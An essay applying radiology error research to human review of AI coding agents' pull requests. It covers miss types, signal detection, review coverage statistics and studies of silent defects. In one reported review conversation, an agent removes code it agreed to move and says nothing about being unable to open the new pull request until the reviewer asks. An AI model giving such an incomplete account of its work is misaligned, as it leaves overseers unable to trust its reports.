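# What radiology error research predicts about humans reviewing AI agents' code changes

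## Reading scans and reviewing code changes

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have run experiments on why radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, overlook visible abnormalities. Code reviewers do a similar kind of inspection in software engineering. They read a change before it goes into a shared program and decide whether to accept it. More and more of those changes come from AI coding agents, which plan, write and test code with little step-by-step direction. Researchers have run far fewer controlled experiments on code reviewers than on radiologists. But both jobs involve searching for subtle faults in mostly sound material, so radiology's results may suggest when code reviewers will fail.

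### The two tasks

A radiologist might review a batch of fifty screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. A case usually consists of two views of each breast, often with images from an earlier visit and a short clinical history. The radiologist looks for masses, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, then either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for further tests. The images are ambiguous because they show a three-dimensional breast in two dimensions, so strands of tissue at different depths can cross and look like a single star-shaped structure. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, so a batch of fifty will usually contain none. Radiologists miss an estimated 20–30% of the cancers that are present.

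An agent submits its code to a developer as a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before it is merged into the main program. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a workflow in which the agent opens the pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review. The developer sees a description of the change, the results of automated tests, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. They can approve the change, fetch the code and edit it themselves, or request revisions, which the agent makes when someone with write access mentions it in a comment.

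Finding defects is only part of reviewing a code change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers interpreting a change's intent, assessing its risks, asking for clarification and weighing the tests before they decide whether the project can safely take it. The 239 practitioners it surveyed said the effort they would give an AI-authored change depended on its scope, its stated reasons, evidence beyond the automated checks, and whether a person would own the code afterwards.

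### What corresponds to what

| Screening mammography | Review of an agent's pull request |
|---|---|
| One woman's images | One pull request |
| Abnormality | Defect |
| Clinical history, earlier images | Description, existing code |
| Recall for further tests | Request for changes |
| Return to routine screening | Approval |
| Cancer found after a clear screen | Bug found after merge |

A recall is only loosely comparable to a rejected code change, because a recall means that somebody suspected something in the image, while developers reject changes for many reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found a clear failure of the agent's work in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as duplicated or abandoned work, and the remaining 33.1% had no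 observable reason. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer saw a defect.

Neither doctors nor developers learn of all their misses, which is a problem for both sides of the table's last row. Wolfe points out that a patient with an overlooked cancer may leave the clinic and never be seen again by the researcher who would have counted the error. In software, the closest equivalent to a later diagnosis is a follow-up fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces such fixes for merged agent pull requests, using human validation and a language model to check the candidates. This method can't detect bugs that nobody runs into, because there is no fix to trace.

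The largest difference between reading scans and reviewing code is that code can be run. Automated tests usually execute a change before a person reads it, and the reviewer can run it again with inputs of their own choosing. In mammography, the closest equivalent is a biopsy, which comes only after the scan is read. Good tests remove the defects that show up when the program runs, which leaves the reviewer with silent defects, those that pass the available automated checks. These should be fewer than the defects in untested code and, on average, harder to spot. Experiments on visual search don't cover reviewers who run the code as well as read it.

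Whether code is defective depends on what it was meant to do, whereas the presence of a tumour doesn't depend on anyone's intent. For example, a function that rounds prices down is defective only if the shop doesn't round down. A pull request's description therefore does more than a clinical history, because it helps establish what counts as a defect. When an agent writes both the code and the description, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Rahman and colleagues distinguish correctness from reviewability. A correct change can still be very hard to review if it lacks the context, evidence and human accountability that a reviewer needs to work productively.

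Finally, the reviewer can question the author. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations attached to particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Requests for clarification made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code, but only 17% of those on agent-written code. The answers are also sometimes of little use. In one sixteen-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed and removed the code, but it didn't say that it could not create a new pull request until the reviewer asked where it was.

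### Hits, misses and the two numbers behind them

When a pull request contains a defect, the reviewer either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss, or false negative). Reporting a defect in a sound pull request is a false alarm, or false positive. Sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. Wolfe warns that psychologists often use "sensitivity" for a different quantity, d′. Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for.

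A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who objects to everything never misses. Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts for sound cases follow a bell curve, and those for defective cases follow a second curve of the same width, shifted towards more evidence. The reader reports a defect whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader:

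d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between them, and a higher value means fewer reports. The formulas can be derived by putting the centre of the sound cases at 0, the centre of the defective cases at d′ and the threshold at k. The share of defective cases beyond the threshold then has a z of d′ − k, and the share of sound cases beyond it has a z of −k. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing the sign gives k − d′/2, which is c.

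Suppose Ana and Ben each review the same 200 pull requests, 100 defective and 100 sound. Ana flags 84 of the defective ones and 16 of the sound ones, so her d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.0, and her c is 0. Ben flags 50 defective ones and 2 sound ones, so his d′ is 0 − (−2.05), or about 2.1, and his c is about 1.0. Ben misses about three times as many defects as Ana, even though he tells good code from bad at least as well as she does, because he wants more evidence before he objects. Teaching him to spot bugs would do little about that, but changing how he sees the downsides of objecting might do a lot.

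Ben's caution is easier to understand when defects are rare. If each of them reviews 1,000 pull requests, of which 20 are defective, and their rates stay the same, Ana raises about 17 true alarms and 157 false ones, while Ben raises 10 true and about 20 false. Ana catches more defects, but about nine in ten of her objections are mistaken, and her colleagues may well stop listening to her.

Counting gets harder when a case can contain several findings. Wolfe gives the example of a cervical smear on which a reader correctly marks one abnormal cell, misses another and circles a normal one, so a single slide produces a hit, a miss and a false alarm. Similarly, a reviewer may block a pull request over a harmless naming choice but miss a security hole twenty lines below it. That review counts as a hit if each pull request is scored as a whole, but as a miss and a false alarm if each location is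 scored separately.

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which cases are defective. This takes work even in radiology, and Wolfe remarks on how hard it is to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Researchers who study programmers can avoid this problem by planting defects in the code.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In 2026, human review of code changes ranges from close reading to none. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described their team's rules to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. An AI reviewer checks every pull request, and a responsible engineer also reads the most critical changes. For some changes to the outer layers of the product, only the AI reviews them. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code,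 now lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the number a project requires, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off unless an administrator turns it on.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of who reviews agents' code changes. It covers 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough mark of popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews by AI agents only, and 15.9% had some human participation. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was nearly the same for both, at 30.1% for the agents' and 30.8% for the people's.

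In those projects, though, about a quarter of humans' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Another 8.5% of the comments on agents' pull requests, such as commands to rerun the tests, dealt with other automated tools. Duma and colleagues class the remaining 65.5% as human review, a category that includes remarks as slight as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

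In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human-written ones. The 61.4% figure is therefore not a good guide to the present, and the two teams also counted differently.

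However, we can infer little about independence from this kind of coverage. The following figures from Agarwal and colleagues are averages across projects over the whole period, including the early months, so the no-review share is well above 12%.

| Humans taking part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the pull request's own author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
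| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "the author" is usually the developer who set the agent to work. The table's meaning depends on whether that developer counts as a second reader. If so, independent review is more common than for human code, but if the agent is only a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work and independent review has dropped sharply. Treating the agent as a tool seems safer for comparisons with radiology, because the developer starts reading the diff already knowing what they asked for and hoping to see it done.

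When reviewers do discuss a change, the discussion is short. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations averaged 1.76 comments when humans reviewed human-written code and 11.8% more, or about two, when they reviewed agent-written code. The extra comments do not necessarily mean closer reading, as the example of the agent that could not open a pull request shows.

These studies cannot distinguish a person who reads a diff carefully, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment from one who never opened it. Duma and colleagues had to class both as unreviewed. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests without any human comment, and still found no visible feedback or reviewer's correction in 79.1% of the 364 merged pull requests they inspected. Records can also overstate review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a private company repository where a recorded approval did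 not show that a person had read the change, and where one of the two engineers reported not reading every line.

Researchers also cannot always tell which changes came from agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) counts 27,842 pull requests from undisclosed agents and 10,779 from disclosed ones, all for infrastructure code (the files that configure servers and networks). Developers merged 87.4% of the undisclosed group and 76.3% of the disclosed group, so openly labelled agent work may not represent the rest.

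Merge rates don't measure reviewers' accuracy either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that pull requests reviewed only by AI agents were merged 45.2% of the time, against 68.4% with human-only review, but we can't tell which group of reviewers judged better without knowing which changes were defective. Public records can show who commented and how soon a change was merged, but not the reviewers' hit rate.

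### What a prediction has to say

Radiology's experiments can fill some of that gap by supplying predictions, if those predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong. "Reviewers get careless" is too vague. A usable prediction includes the direction of an effect, the conditions under which it should appear, and a result that would count against it.

The prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when targets are rare. If this effect applies to code review, reviewers who see few defective changes will miss a larger share of the defects than reviewers who see many. This prediction assumes that the defects are equally hard to find in both groups, that reviewers have seen enough changes to form an expectation, and that they must find the defects by reading. An experimenter could test it by planting the same defects in two queues of pull requests, one mostly sound and the other half defective.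 If reviewers found the same share of the defects in both queues, and the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, the prediction would be wrong. If a test suite caught the planted defects before anyone read the code, the experiment would not test the prediction.

False alarms matter as much as misses. If reviewers in the mostly sound queue report fewer real defects and also raise fewer false alarms, with d′ unchanged, their criterion has risen and they have become like Ben. If d′ falls, they have become worse at telling defective code from sound code, and asking them to report more would mostly add false alarms.

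Only experiments on programmers can show how large an effect is in code review. A doubling of misses among radiologists is no reason to expect a doubling among programmers, because the defects, tools and working habits are all different.

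## Why reviewers miss defects they have looked at

Eye tracking shows that radiologists look directly at many of the abnormalities they miss, though there are others they never look at. If the same is true of code reviewers, a record that someone opened every file and scrolled to the end is weak evidence that they would have noticed a bug.

### Three kinds of miss

A person searching an image moves their eyes in quick jumps and pauses between them. Each pause, or fixation, gives a clear view of only a small area. Researchers can record these fixations to check whether a radiologist's eyes landed on an abnormality that the radiologist didn't report.

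In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye-movement recordings to classify the misses of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round spots that are sometimes cancer. Wu and Wolfe (2019) explain the three types of miss in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never fixate on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the clinician noticed anything. In a decision error, they stay longer or keep coming back, which suggests that the clinician looked more closely at the spot and then judged it normal. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the clinicians had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

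The boundary between recognition and decision errors is a convention. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the original cut-off as 600 milliseconds of looking, while other accounts give 480 milliseconds or a full second. There may be no natural boundary. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) reports that Cain and colleagues analysed thousands of laboratory searches and found little evidence for two distinct kinds of error. The data better fitted a model in which a viewer looking at an item gathers evidence about it until they have enough to decide. For code review, the more useful distinction is between search errors and the other two kinds, because only search errors would show up in a record of what the reviewer had viewed.

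Radiologists can react to a nodule without being aware of it. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, in *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, found that radiologists' eye movements and pupil size changed when they looked directly at nodules they failed to recognise. The study was small, with six radiologists and 16 nodules, according to *Using Eye Tracking to Understand Non-Conscious Detection of Small Lung Nodules*, a case study by SR Research, which makes eye trackers.

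### How radiologists' misses divide

In *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (2021), Wolfe, Wu and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 17 readers, nearly all of them radiologists or radiologists in training. Each reader examined 80 mammograms, 60 with one cancerous mass and 20 normal. The reader either clicked on a mass or declared the breast normal, and the first click ended the case.

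The readers clicked on about 60% of the masses. Of the misses, 34% were search errors, 27% were recognition errors and 39% were decision errors. So in about two thirds of the misses, the reader's eyes had landed on the mass or within 1.5 degrees of its centre, which is a little over a centimetre on the screen. In some of the misses, the reader had clicked on a harmless spot instead, which ended the case before they could look further. Without those cases, the split was 25% search, 25% recognition and 50% decision errors.

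Looking near a mass was often not enough to find it. When readers paused their eyes within two degrees of a mass they hadn't yet looked at directly, their next eye movement went to the mass only about 30% of the time. The readers weren't giving up early either. When they missed a mass without clicking elsewhere, they had covered about as much of the image as when they correctly cleared a normal breast.

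This test was artificial. Three quarters of the cases contained cancer, and the readers saw only one view of one breast, at reduced resolution. Wolfe and colleagues note that the result on coverage might change if cancers were rare.

Search errors are a larger problem in CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of hundreds of slices. For *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), Rubin and colleagues inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide, into 40 lung scans and had 13 radiologists read the scans. The researchers counted a nodule as looked at if a radiologist's gaze came within 50 pixels of it, or about 3 cm in the lung. The radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds on each scan, and their gaze covered only 27% of the lung.

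In *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, Rubin (2015) reports that radiologists, on average, never looked near 25% of the nodules and reported 65% of those they did look near, for an overall sensitivity of 49%. They looked near about half of the nodules they missed, or 26 of every 100 nodules overall. Radiologists who covered more of the lung also tended to find more nodules, with a correlation of 0.62, so viewing more does help when there is a lot to view.

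The split between types of error also depends on how the images are presented. Williams and Drew describe a study of 3D colonography, in which the reader moves through a virtual reconstruction of the patient's colon. There were almost no search errors, and most of the misses were recognition errors. Scrolling through a short diff may be more like this than like searching a lung image, because the reader sees the whole change in order.

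### What proof of viewing is worth

Nearly all correct reports come after the reader has looked at the abnormality. In the CT study, the gaze had come near the nodule in 990 of 992 correct detections. Sensitivity is therefore approximately a product of two probabilities:

sensitivity ≈ P(looked at) × P(reported, if looked at)

For the average radiologist in that study, sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. If a tool made sure that radiologists looked at every nodule, the first probability would rise to 1 and sensitivity to 0.65, provided that the overlooked nodules were no harder to recognise than the others. The radiologists would still miss 35 nodules in every 100, compared with 51 before.

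Radiology error research predicts that code reviewers will miss a substantial share of the defects in lines they have demonstrably looked at. An experimenter could test this by planting defects in a diff and tracking reviewers' eyes. If reviewers reported nearly every defect they looked at, the prediction would be wrong, and proof that a reviewer had looked at a line would be strong evidence that they had caught any defect in it. A scrolling record is weaker proof than eye-tracking data because a line can appear on the screen without anyone reading it.

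A viewing record is probably more useful for larger changes. In a twenty-line diff, most reviewers will look at every line, so search errors should be few and the record should add almost nothing. In a change to forty files, reviewers may skip some files, perhaps depending on the order in which the tool lists them, and the record would then catch some of these omissions.

The time cut-offs don't carry over to code. A long look at one spot in an X-ray suggests suspicion, because there is little other reason to keep looking there. A programmer may spend ten seconds on a line only because it is hard to follow. It would therefore be hard to tell recognition errors from decision errors in code by looking time alone.

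A reviewer's assurance that they read every line may not be good evidence that they did. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on 12 places they had looked at. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Reading code takes longer and probably leaves a better memory of what was there, but a sincere reviewer could still be wrong.

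Eye tracking might help correct misses as well as classify them. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything, and the radiologists' performance improved. Wu and Wolfe note that telling people where they had looked didn't seem to help in other settings. In code review, the same method would often send reviewers back to lines that were difficult but not defective.

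### Defects that the diff doesn't show

Every line of a diff can look right while the evidence of a defect is in another file, in the requirements or in the system where the program will run, whereas the evidence for a visible mass in a mammogram is in the image.

Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues (2022), in *Which bugs are missed in code reviews*, looked for such misses in open-source Apache Software Foundation projects. Three analysts searched for reports of bugs in 3,261 pull requests that had received reviews or comments after being merged. They could classify 187 missed bugs in 173 pull requests. Of these bugs, 51% were semantic, meaning the code didn't do what the requirements or the programmer intended. Another 15.5% were build problems, 7.5% incompatibilities with other software or hardware, and 4.3% configuration errors.

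One of the pull requests, in the Tika project, used version 2.9.4 of a library that had a known security vulnerability. The version number doesn't look wrong, so a reviewer would have had to check it against a list of vulnerabilities. Another pull request, in Kafka, broke the build by removing a constructor, which is code that creates objects. To foresee that, a reviewer presumably needed to know what else relied on the constructor.

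A reviewer who reads the whole diff but never opens the file that contradicts it has made a kind of search error. The viewing record would still be complete because it covers only the diff, so full viewing should be least informative for defects that depend on something outside the change.

The study gives only indirect support for this. The categories suggest where the evidence was, but Khoshnoud and colleagues didn't record its location. Their percentages are shares of the missed bugs, not miss rates, so semantic bugs may have the largest share only because programmers write more of them. Half of the bugs came from Kafka, and the study included only bugs that caused enough trouble for somebody to comment.

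### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an AI coding agent's mistakes when the automated checks pass. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, participants asked the agent to write a function, and could then read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

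In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks:

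| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List the members who checked in to each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put waitlist requests in order | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
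| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The hardest defect was a single wrong comparison. The code tested whether a class started before *or at* the time the previous one ended, when it should have tested only for "before". It therefore merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that started at ten. Eleven of the twelve participants given this task handed it in with the defect.

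Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Prior experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share resolved also rose between rounds, from 10 of 36 defects (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%).

Participants were about equally confident whether they had resolved the defect or not. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. This changed little after they saw their first-round results. In the second round, their confidence averaged 3.94 when they failed and 4.22 when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 3.49 for failures and 4.14 for successes across both rounds. These ratings were mainly useful for comparing one person's own tasks, because someone who always claimed to be thorough wasn't necessarily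 more thorough than anyone else.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code and testing the fix, so the gap doesn't show that slower reading would have caught more defects. The refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, about six minutes.

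### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, using the participants' messages to the agent, the tests they ran and the edits they made:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
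| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few failures came from doing nothing more. The most common problem was checking without a particular fault in mind, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the refund task, such checks would probably have missed the defect, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have passed. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

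In five tasks, the participant had the incorrect output in front of them but didn't realise what it meant. These failures are the closest match to decision errors in radiology. Participants recognised four defects but failed to fix them, and in signal detection terms these are not misses. Counting them as hits raises the hit rate from 39% to 45%.

Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds (in about 91% of tasks), so the improvement in the second round came from better checks. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42% in the first round, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterwards.

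These results fit the prediction that activity and viewing are poor guides to detection, but they don't test it directly. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and general measures such as fixations per minute didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. The analysis didn't establish whether participants looked at the faulty line, so we can't sort the misses into Kundel's three kinds. We also can't tell whether the better performers had a higher d′ or were just readier to suspect a fault, because there is no false-alarm rate for the correct code.

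The sample was also small, with 23 participants who rated themselves as intermediate programmers and only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success depended more on the defect than on skill or round, so a different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average. Wolfe and colleagues similarly found that accuracy in reading mammograms depended much more on the case than on the reader. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals catch silent defects in real projects. The finding that confidence stayed high while success ranged from 8% to 75% depends less on how hard the tasks were on average.

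### After a visible failure

A failed check might make people more suspicious of whatever the agent writes next. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. If this effect is real, a single success undid most of the caution that the failure had produced.

The evidence for it is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and a statistical test that treated each person as one unit gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two groups also faced partly different defects, which matters a lot when success rates range from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's average difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

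Visible failures also made no difference overall. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects before the visible failure in a round and about 40% of those after it. This comparison is imperfect because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the start of the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive rather than conclusive. A convincing test would need many more people and would place the same defects at different distances from a failure.

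### Knowing that AI wrote the code

Reviewers might compensate for these weaknesses if they knew that the code came from AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a large language model and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

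Participants spent longer fixating on a passage when it had the label. The extra time was negligible for very short or simple code but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. The length of their saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as a sign of closer, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without examining it more thoroughly. But saccade length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, because a reviewer could reread the same lines with the same eye movements and understand them better the second time.

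The researchers had inserted faults into the files, but they chose not to measure whether participants found them and told participants that they wouldn't be assessed. The study therefore can't show whether the label improved detection. Success went with longer times in *Looks Fine to Me*, but those times included fixing the code, so they can't be used to infer that the label helped. In radiology, long looks are also typical of decision errors.

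The prompt may have been more useful than the warning. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. The prompt gave them some of the evidence about intent that a diff lacks. Using it may also explain part of the extra time they spent on the labelled code.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the new functions in a pull request resembled functions that the project already had. In 617 pull requests from one project, the average similarity score for the closest match was 1.87 times as high for agents as for people. A diff doesn't show unnecessary duplication, so a reviewer has to know that the older function exists to notice it. If a bug later turns up in both copies, a developer may fix only one of them.

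The same researchers ran an automatic emotion classifier on review comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' code scored higher than those on people's code for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* makes the stronger claim that, according to this research, reviewers "actually feel better".

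The comments don't establish either claim. The classifier was trained on general English and may misclassify technical discussion, and the study didn't measure whether reviewers noticed the duplicated code. People may also see little point in getting angry at a machine. Many of their comments are the instructions to AI agents that Duma and colleagues counted. A classifier would probably score these as neutral however carefully the person had read the code. A better test would be to plant a copy of an existing function in a change and count how many reviewers object.

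## What reviewers expect to find

Radiologists can look straight at an abnormality and miss it because they are searching for something else. Code reviewers also start with an idea of what to look for, which may come from their instructions, the description of the change or what they asked the agent to do. That idea may affect which defects they notice.

### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on another task. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

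Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83%) didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that showed the gorilla, and 12 of the 20 looked directly at it, so most of the misses were not search errors.

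The gorilla is an odd test, because radiologists have no reason to look for one in a lung. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic study by Williams and colleagues. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. In that scan, 66% of the radiologists missed the breast mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. In a follow-up study by Williams and colleagues, radiologists received a list of abnormalities that might appear, and only 3% missed the breast mass.

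The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because the two figures come from separate studies. Radiologists in the first study had also read six scans looking only for nodules before they reached the one with the breast mass, which may have strengthened a habit of ignoring everything else.

Hults and colleagues also cite a comparison of MRI readings for 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists looking for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Since every patient had lesions, the comparison can't show whether the targeted readers would also have raised more false alarms.

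Narrow instructions don't always make readers miss more elsewhere. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 18 readers believed a set of abdominal scans came from liver donors, and 19 believed they came from kidney donors. Each group searched the donated organ more thoroughly but wasn't significantly better at finding abnormalities there than in the other organ. The study was small, and the scans contained several abnormalities, so readers may have learned to expect them anywhere.

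Experience seems to give little protection against missing the unexpected. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund et al., 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a fingerprint. Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant detail. A senior programmer may similarly be much better than a junior one at checking whether a change works, but no better at noticing a problem they weren't checking for.

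### Incidental findings

An incidental finding is an abnormality that may matter to the patient but isn't what the doctor ordered the scan to look for. For example, a radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may find lung cancer. Unlike the gorilla, incidental findings are things radiologists know they should report, so Hults and colleagues don't count missing one as a clear case of inattentional blindness. Code reviewers are usually in the same position, since their colleagues would want to hear about a security hole even in a change to the page layout.

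In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) recreated the problem in the laboratory with people who had no medical training. Participants memorised three particular pictures, such as one of a rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture, then searched displays of up to 12 objects for any of these targets. When 80% of the targets were the particular pictures, participants missed 5% of the pictures and 37.5% of the category targets, although they knew that both counted. Rarity explains part of this gap, since participants missed 9% of the pictures and 23% of the category targets when the two kinds were equally common.

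One possible explanation is that people learn when to give up a search from how long their successful searches take. If most targets are easy to find, people will often stop too soon to find the hard ones.

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) tested three remedies on a similar task. The first was a reminder. After every ten or so searches, participants saw a display with a red box around one object, often a category target, and said whether it was a target. The reminders made no difference to the ordinary searches, in which participants missed about 30% of the category targets. With only one category to remember, they still missed 26%. They recognised 98% of the category targets in the red boxes, so they hadn't forgotten the categories.

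Nartker and colleagues then asked two questions about each display, one about the particular pictures and one about the categories. Participants missed 35% of the category targets. They spent just over two seconds on the first question and about one second on the second, so the second question prompted little further searching.

Only a full checklist helped, one that made participants answer yes or no for each of the six targets before moving on. They missed about 18% of the category targets, compared with 36.6% for people in the 2017 study who searched the same mix of displays without a checklist. But each display took about 8.5 seconds with the checklist, and a list of everything that could be wrong with a chest scan or a pull request would have far more than six items.

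### How clinical history directs search

A clinical history gives the radiologist an idea of what to look for. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and concluded that clinical information makes reports more accurate. In a later study of cancer patients, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers' accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% when they had the history.

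The timing of the history matters. In one study that Castillo and colleagues review, nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they read the history first, 0.693 when they read it after viewing the images and 0.675 when they had no history. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. The history therefore seems to have helped mainly by directing the search, rather than by changing how readers judged what they had already seen.

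More specific information can also improve discriminability. Seven readers looked for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays, first with a written history and later with a diagram of the painful spot as well. With the diagram, their sensitivity rose from 67% to 73%, and the share of feet without fractures that they correctly cleared rose from 93% to 94%. These changes raised their discriminability (d′) from about 1.9 to about 2.2.

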